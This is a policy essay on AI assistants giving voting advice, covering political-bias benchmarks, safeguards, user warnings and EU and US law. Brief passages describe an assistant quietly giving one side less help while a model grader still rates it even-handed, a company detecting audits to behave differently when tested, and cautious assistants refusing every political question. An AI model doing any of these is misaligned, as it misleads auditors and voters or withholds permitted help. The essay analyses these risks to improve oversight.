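Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts. The tester sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A second model then checks whether both replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and separately records refusals and how often the replies mention opposing views.

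| Model | Published | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 98.3% |
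| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

In the 2025 comparison, Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It found that a system prompt can noticeably change the score, so the results are not fully comparable. The figure for Mythos 5.1 is without a system prompt.

The October scores come from *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site found no mention in Anthropic's announcement of how many pairs were tested, what graded them or the margin of error. In the site's own test of 36 pairs, a judge from outside Anthropic rated the replies of two Claude models even-handed in 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of 90%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)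 for Opus 5.5 also describes the model as slightly more even-handed than its predecessor.

The results also depend on the grader. In Anthropic's 2025 checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Agreement between models shows that they apply similar standards, but those standards could still be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An assistant could therefore politely give one side less help and still be rated even-handed.

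OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A model grades the replies for signs of political bias, such as covering only one side. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). OpenAI still cites this evaluation in the election policy it updated in October 2026, but gives no score there for its current models.

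Anthropic lists several gaps in its test: it focuses on American politics, covers only one reply to one short prompt, and weights every topic equally regardless of how much voters care about it. A larger gap for voting advice is that neither company's test includes requests to pick a party for a voter, so an assistant with a large tilt could still get a perfect score.

A higher score may also have nothing to do with elections. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from its predecessor's 94.9%, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests that the model try to convince the user. Anthropic's separate election test uses 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. It is useful for checking whether Claude refuses to help with things like election misinformation, but a model can pass it however politically biased it is.

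Companies could close the gap by testing their assistants on constructed profiles before each release, in every country with a major election that year. They already have the models and the computing power, and VAAs supply the questions. They should run the tests with the public app's instructions and search switched on, and report each party's hit rate and tilt.

### Safeguards around the answer

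Several smaller design choices can reduce particular errors under any of the defaults except refusal.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off for election questions | Different answers to voters with the same views | A push that every user gets |
| Party documents as sources | Wrong positions and partisan websites | Vague or missing promises |
| Random party order | An advantage for whoever comes first | Slant in the content |
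| An independent VAA as a tool | Unstable and incorrect matches | The VAA's own choices |
| Warnings to users | Too much trust in the answer | The tilt itself |

Turning memory off follows what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, where a model gives roughly the same answer whatever information it has about the user. In the Princeton audit, memory moved ChatGPT's answers only slightly toward the user's party, so turning it off would help only a little on average. The drawback is also small, because the assistant can ask the voter what she cares about. She then knows which facts about her the advice depends on.

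Restricting sources to party documents would have kept the Ballot Brief, the one-man election site, out of ChatGPT's answers. It would not fix every error about positions, because even Wahl.Chat, which worked from manifestos, often differed from the parties' own answers. Where parties have answered a voting advice application (VAA), those answers are a better source because they address the exact statement. An assistant also needs independent reporting for questions about a party's record in government, because with party documents alone it would repeat the party's own account.

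Listing parties in random order is easy, but it evens out the advantage of being listed first only across many users, since each voter still sees one party first. The assistant has to set the order with an actual random number, because a model that generates a "random" list itself may keep starting with the same familiar names.

Using a VAA as a tool would do the most to make matches correct and repeatable. Its weak point is that the assistant has to turn a conversation into questionnaire answers, and it can misread the voter. If she writes that rents are out of control, the assistant might record her as agreeing with a rent cap, although she may prefer more building. Enough small misreadings in the same direction would tilt the results again, even if the matching formula is sound. The assistant should therefore show her each recorded answer and let her correct it before it calculates the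 match.

### Warning users

A warning is meant to change how people read an assistant's answer without changing the answer itself. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In each experiment, some participants, chosen at random, read a short text before talking to a chatbot about politics. The text said that language models make honest mistakes, may present information selectively, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". The chatbot then argued against each participant's position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had started near the middle.

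The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and the topic of housing. The second used Grok 4.5 and one of 15 political questions. Without a warning, participants moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 100. The warning cut this movement by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points. This looks smaller because the two calculations weight the topics differently, and the chatbots moved people much further on some topics than on others.

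In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This had no detectable advantage over the general warning. That is encouraging for companies, because they can give a general warning without knowing which way their chatbot leans. The warning had no significant effect on people's overall trust in AI.

These results may not carry over to voting advice. The researchers had told the chatbots to persuade, so the warning was true and relevant. Participants also read it just before a single conversation, whereas a voter who sees the same line under every reply for months will probably stop noticing it. Orchinik and Rand also measured attitudes right after the conversation and did not measure votes.

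If the effect did carry over in full, an uptake of 3% would fall to about 1.6%, and any tilt would move about half as many votes. But the warning doesn't help voters tell a good match from a bad one, so it would also make poorly informed voters less likely to follow good advice that could help them. Warnings therefore make most sense for free-form answers, where the company can't vouch for the match. For a computed match, the voter needs to see the near-ties and the answers that produced them.

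## Checking the companies from outside

A company can adopt good safeguards for voting advice and drop them a month later without telling anyone. The makers of voting advice applications (VAAs) have less freedom, because parties, academics and courts have held them to account.

### Outside checks on voting advice applications

Outsiders can check the Wahl-O-Mat mainly because its formula is published. A party that ranks low can recompute the result and find out why. An assistant would allow the same check only if it computed its matches with a published formula.

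VAA makers also have professional standards. A meeting of about 30 political scientists in Lausanne in May 2013 produced the Lausanne Declaration, which Stockinger and colleagues describe as a set of minimal standards for all VAAs. It covers the questionnaire, the matching method and the ethics of running a VAA. In *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues call it the only attempt so far to set such standards and consider it largely outdated, partly because language models and chatbots have changed the field. AI companies could sign an updated version that commits them to showing near-ties and reporting each party's hit rate. But a declaration is voluntary, and a company that broke it would risk only its reputation.

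Editorial boards might be easier to copy. Before a campaign starts, an AI company could ask an outside group, like the one that drafts the Wahl-O-Mat's statements, to decide which facts about each party its assistant should mention. The group would not control how the assistant words those facts, so someone would still have to test the answers.

Courts can force changes to voting advice tools. On May 20, 2019, six days before Germany voted in the European election, a court in Cologne banned the voting advice app Wahl-O-Mat until its makers revised it, according to DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019). The app let users compare themselves with at most eight parties at once. The small party Volt complained, and the court agreed that the limit put lesser-known parties at a disadvantage and violated their constitutional right to equal opportunities.

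Stefan Marschall, a political scientist in Düsseldorf, objected that the Wahl-O-Mat preselected no party and that users could change their selection as often as they liked, as Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* reports. Both points are true, but a user who can pick only eight parties will probably pick those she has heard of. The agency that runs the tool settled the case and committed to changing the display, according to a letter from the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung. The tool was back online before the vote.

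A party wronged by an assistant would have a harder case than Volt did. Volt could see the eight-party limit on the screen, whereas an assistant's political tilt shows up only across thousands of answers. The Wahl-O-Mat also belongs to the federal government, which must treat parties equally, while a private company has at most a weaker duty to do so. Although Volt won, it had asked for a better tool, and the ruling instead left voters without the Wahl-O-Mat for part of the last week of the campaign.

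### The AI Act and voting advice

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those intended to influence an election or how people vote. These systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements on accuracy and on risks to fundamental rights before releasing them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this entry. They count an AI tool that compares a voter's views with party positions and picks the closest match as high-risk, whether or not it changes anyone's vote. They exclude a questionnaire with fixed scoring because it is not an AI system. The Wahl-O-Mat's points system therefore seems to fall outside the rules.

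The Commission's draft leaves a general assistant outside the high-risk category if it has sufficient safeguards, for example if it clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice, or gives only neutral information such as voting times and links to parties' websites. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) infers that an assistant without such safeguards could count as a voting advice tool. EPD welcomes this implication but complains that the Commission has not stated it prominently, and it wants the final version to specify which safeguards are enough.

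A test involving Hungarian parties shows how hard it can be to tell whether an assistant has recommended a party. According to Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), Gemini openly recommended the governing party, Fidesz, when given a profile with that party's views. ChatGPT avoided explicit recommendations, but when given the profile of the opposition party Tisza, it named a much smaller party as a closest match in half of its answers and never put Tisza first. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT had recommended nobody, and a regulator could reply that naming the closest match is what a voting advice tool does.

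The draft also gives more weight to a system's intended purpose than to its effect. A campaign's own chatbot would be high-risk even if it persuaded nobody. The draft excludes systems that influence votes unintentionally, so an accidental tilt like Gemini's toward the AfD would not by itself make an assistant high-risk.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool decides its purpose, and may therefore take on the legal duties of its provider. This makes sense for a start-up that turns a general model into an election adviser, but little sense for a voter at home, because voters will not carry out a risk assessment before asking about a policy such as the minimum wage.

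The draft could also discourage the most useful default, in which an assistant turns a conversation into questionnaire answers and runs them through the Wahl-O-Mat. The high-risk rules probably apply to a company that sets this default, even though the same calculation is exempt on the Wahl-O-Mat's own website. A company can avoid the rules by having its assistant refuse to advise voters. The Commission could avoid discouraging the more useful default by exempting assistants that let voters confirm each answer, pass the answers to a tool with fixed scoring and show the result unchanged.

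The draft can still change, as EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the EU has postponed the duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The amendment that delayed them took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Liberties' *Democracy & Justice*. France will therefore elect a president in the spring of 2027, before the rules apply.

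Another part of the Act already requires the companies behind the most capable models to assess and reduce foreseeable "systemic" risks, which Simon says include harm to democratic processes. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties do not depend on intention, so in principle an accidental tilt could breach them. But nobody has said how large a tilt must be to count as systemic, and a company could argue that a shift of a few thousand votes is too small.

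A fine could also come very late. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports on a draft procedure in which any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to ten years in total. By then, a party that lost seats because of a tilt in an assistant's voting advice might have fought two more elections.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

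The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to elections.

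The decision is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It is unclear whether the new duties cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including them, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems". The distinction means nothing to a voter, who asks her question in the same box either way. Excluding these answers could also give OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT search less, which would make its answers about new parties and late candidates worse.

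This is part of the gap that Liberties describes. Simon argues that assistants do not fit the legal category of search engines, because they write a personalised answer instead of listing pages, and that no public body specifically oversees the election advice they give. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Liberties asked the EU to treat assistants as very large search engines and to include AI-generated electoral guidance in its risk framework. The August decision met the first request, but only for one company.

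| Service | High-risk rules of the AI Act, from December 2027 | Extra duties under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Wahl-O-Mat | Apparently not, because its scoring is fixed | No |
| A start-up's AI voting adviser | Yes | Only if it becomes very large |
| ChatGPT, answering from a search | Only without sufficient safeguards | Yes, by January 2027 |
| ChatGPT, answering without a search | Only without sufficient safeguards | Unclear |
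| Gemini app and Claude | Only without sufficient safeguards | Not in the August decision |

Accidental bias in the Gemini app or Claude is the hardest case for the rules to cover. If the assistant gives information that looks neutral and doesn't openly recommend how to vote, only the vague duty to reduce systemic risk is likely to apply.

### Free speech and state law in the United States

American law leaves companies much more freedom. At a meeting shortly before the 2026 midterms, the political scientist Lia Merivaki said that no federal law governs AI in elections and urged state and local governments to act (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*).

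A law that required balanced political answers would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it wrote that states may not interfere with private speech to create the ideological balance they prefer. That case was about social media feeds, and whether an assistant's answers count as speech is less certain. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that its chatbots' answers were speech.

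Disclosure rules are more likely to survive in court, because courts often let governments require companies to state plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish the date and text of each prompt change looks safer than a duty to report how biased a model is, because reporting bias forces a company to take a position on a disputed question.

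State laws on AI and elections mostly target deepfakes. California also bans using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving voters about whether it is human, but this hardly affects ChatGPT, whose users know they are talking to a bot. States can use general consumer protection laws to press companies about their chatbots' political answers. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over reports that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might deceive consumers and demanded internal documents.

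### Publishing prompts and announcing changes

Any new check has to deal with errors that several companies share, deliberate bias, and outside pressure, and no single remedy covers all three.

| Remedy | Shared error | Deliberate tilt | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts and change log | No | Reveals it in prompts, not in training | Shows when a change followed a demand |
| Notice before elections | No | Deters last-minute changes | Gives others time to object |
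| Researcher access | Yes | Finds the tilt, not the motive | Finds the tilt, not the motive |
| Standing audits | Yes | Can also find the motive in internal records | Can do so if auditors see correspondence |
| Public VAAs as tools | Yes, where a VAA exists | Leaves less room for it | Shifts some pressure to the VAA |
| Easier switching | Hardly | Reduces one company's reach | Makes officials press more companies |

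xAI already publishes Grok's system prompts. A log would add the date of each change, the reason for it and the name of anyone outside the company who had asked for it. The EU is moving part of the way. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, which closed on November 23, 2026, proposes that very large platforms and search engines record the changes they make to their recommender systems in the six months before a vote. A recommender system selects what users see, and it is unclear whether the term includes an assistant's system prompt. The proposal also asks companies to keep the record, not to publish it.

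Logs are easy to keep, but publishing prompts can help rivals and people who want to get around safeguards. A company could instead publish only a fingerprint of each prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one letter does. An auditor who later reads the full prompt can check that it matches the code from that day, so the company cannot pass off a different prompt as the original. But like a published prompt, the code does not prove that the assistant used that text, and it does not reveal any tilt that comes from training.

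Requiring advance notice would address changes made just before the vote, which are the most useful to a company trying to influence the result. During the last six weeks of a campaign, a company might have to announce any change to its assistant's political answers two weeks ahead. But an assistant serves many countries. If the 27 EU members each held one national election every four years, there would be nearly seven a year, and the six-week periods before them would cover about 40 weeks of the year if none overlapped. The rule would have to be limited to changes that affect answers about the upcoming election, and that limit is hard to define when the change is a new model.

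Companies would also need an exception for urgent corrections, such as fixing a wrong voting deadline. A company could abuse this exception by calling any change urgent, but requiring it to publish the old and new text within a day would make abuse easier to spot.

### Access for researchers and standing audits

Access to the public product is one of the few remedies for shared errors, because it lets researchers compare several assistants against the same benchmark. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers will be able to request internal data on ChatGPT for studies of systemic risk, while others will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on its interface. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, is already using the right to request internal data to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

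The second right may be less useful for studying an assistant than for studying a social network, since each answer goes to one person and may not count as public. The first could be very useful because OpenAI could tell approved researchers how many people in a country asked for voting advice before an election and how often ChatGPT named each party, without revealing any conversation. Those figures would replace the guesses about reach in every current estimate. Requests will take time and staff on both sides, and companies can slow them down by disputing what counts as a systemic risk.

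An audit adds a fixed schedule and, ideally, a right to see internal records. According to Abazorius, MIT's team already repeats its questions every few days, but from outside the companies. Collecting 3,000 answers a week from each of six assistants would produce 216,000 answers over a 12-week campaign. At an assumed five cents per answer, that is about $11,000, so most of the money would go to the people who design the test and check the results. Testing in more languages would add to the cost. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that models were less accurate about voting procedures in Spanish than in English or Chinese, according to Bode and Groome, and the EU has 24 official languages.

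A company can cheat on an audit by detecting when it is being tested, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and asking them through volunteers' accounts. The Digital Services Act also makes companies pay for their own audits, which gives an auditor who wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient. It would be safer if a public body collected the fee and assigned the auditor by lot from an approved list.

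### Public tools and more competition

Governments could also pay for voting advice applications (VAAs) that any assistant may use. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all relied on the parties' own answers and a fixed formula, they could no longer make the same mistake about what a party wants or how well it matches a voter's answers. The extra cost is modest where a VAA already exists, because someone already pays for the questionnaire and the parties' answers. Parties would also have a visible tool to challenge, and could go to court, as Volt did, if it treated them unfairly.

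A company could still evade the tool by calling it rarely, or by adding text suggesting that the second-placed party might be a wiser choice. Contests without a VAA would be as exposed as before. Another option is to put AI inside the VAA. The *Handbook for an Educational Voting Advice Application*, from the Finnish public fund Sitra, recommends careful use of AI to help people understand politics. The VAA would still do the matching, but this approach reaches only voters who visit one.

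Competition law offers a weaker remedy than it seems. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to let users take their data elsewhere. Users could more easily leave an assistant known to be slanted if they had an easy way to move their saved conversations and memories. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could one day become a gatekeeper as a search engine, but it would have to meet a more demanding test than the one in August.

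Most users cannot see a tilt in an assistant's advice, so they will not leave because of one unless an audit reveals it. Adding companies also does little to reduce errors they share. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, going from four equal companies to ten cuts the typical combined tilt only from 92% of a single company's to 91%. Easier switching therefore helps mainly against one company's deliberate tilt. But the memories users export when they switch may reveal their politics, and some users would switch to whichever assistant agreed with them.

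### Keeping oversight out of governments' hands

A government that can punish a company for slanted answers can also decide what counts as slanted. Oversight meant to reduce the companies' influence could therefore give that influence to the government, backed by law. The European Conservative's *EU Online Censorship Poses “Systemic Threat” to Elections, Report Says* covers a report claiming that officials already use the Digital Services Act to press social media companies into silencing opponents, especially on the right and before elections. The outlet is partisan, but the danger does not depend on which side governs, since Missouri's letters and the American procurement order came from Republicans.

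In Hungary, for example, an election regulator loyal to Fidesz could have approved the answers that overlooked Tisza and investigated a company that corrected them.

The risk is smaller if the people who measure the answers cannot order changes to them. After testing chatbots, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters a week before the 2025 election not to base their choice on them, according to International IDEA's *Netherlands*. Voters could decide for themselves whether to follow the warning. The EU's draft election guidelines similarly call for tests, records and a public report after the vote, but not for the deletion of lawful material.

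Several auditors are safer than one, because a government that wanted a false result would have to control all of them. A university, a group of news organisations and a board nominated by all the parties in parliament could each choose a benchmark before seeing any answers, run a test, and publish the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The auditors' funding should cover at least two elections, because a minister can cut a yearly grant after an unwelcome finding. Officials who want a company to change a political answer should have to ask in writing, and the company should have to publish the request within days. Publishing these requests would do more against outside pressure than any test of the answers, because a test cannot show who asked for a change.

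These designs do not remove the objection everywhere. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission judges whether OpenAI has done enough to protect elections and can fine it if it has not. Nobody has defined "enough", so a cautious company may refuse every political question. The least informed voters would lose the most. Splitting the testing from the judging does not help, because the threat of a fine influences answers before anyone tests them.

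Auditors also need people to believe them. International IDEA recounts that after the Dutch vote, the leader of the second-placed party hinted that the national news agency was biased toward the winner. Auditors who report that an assistant favors one side in a close race should expect similar accusations. Such accusations are strongest where the governing party controls the courts and appoints the regulators. There, an official audit could do more harm than no audit, and voters would be better served by universities and newspapers abroad that test the same assistants and publish every answer.
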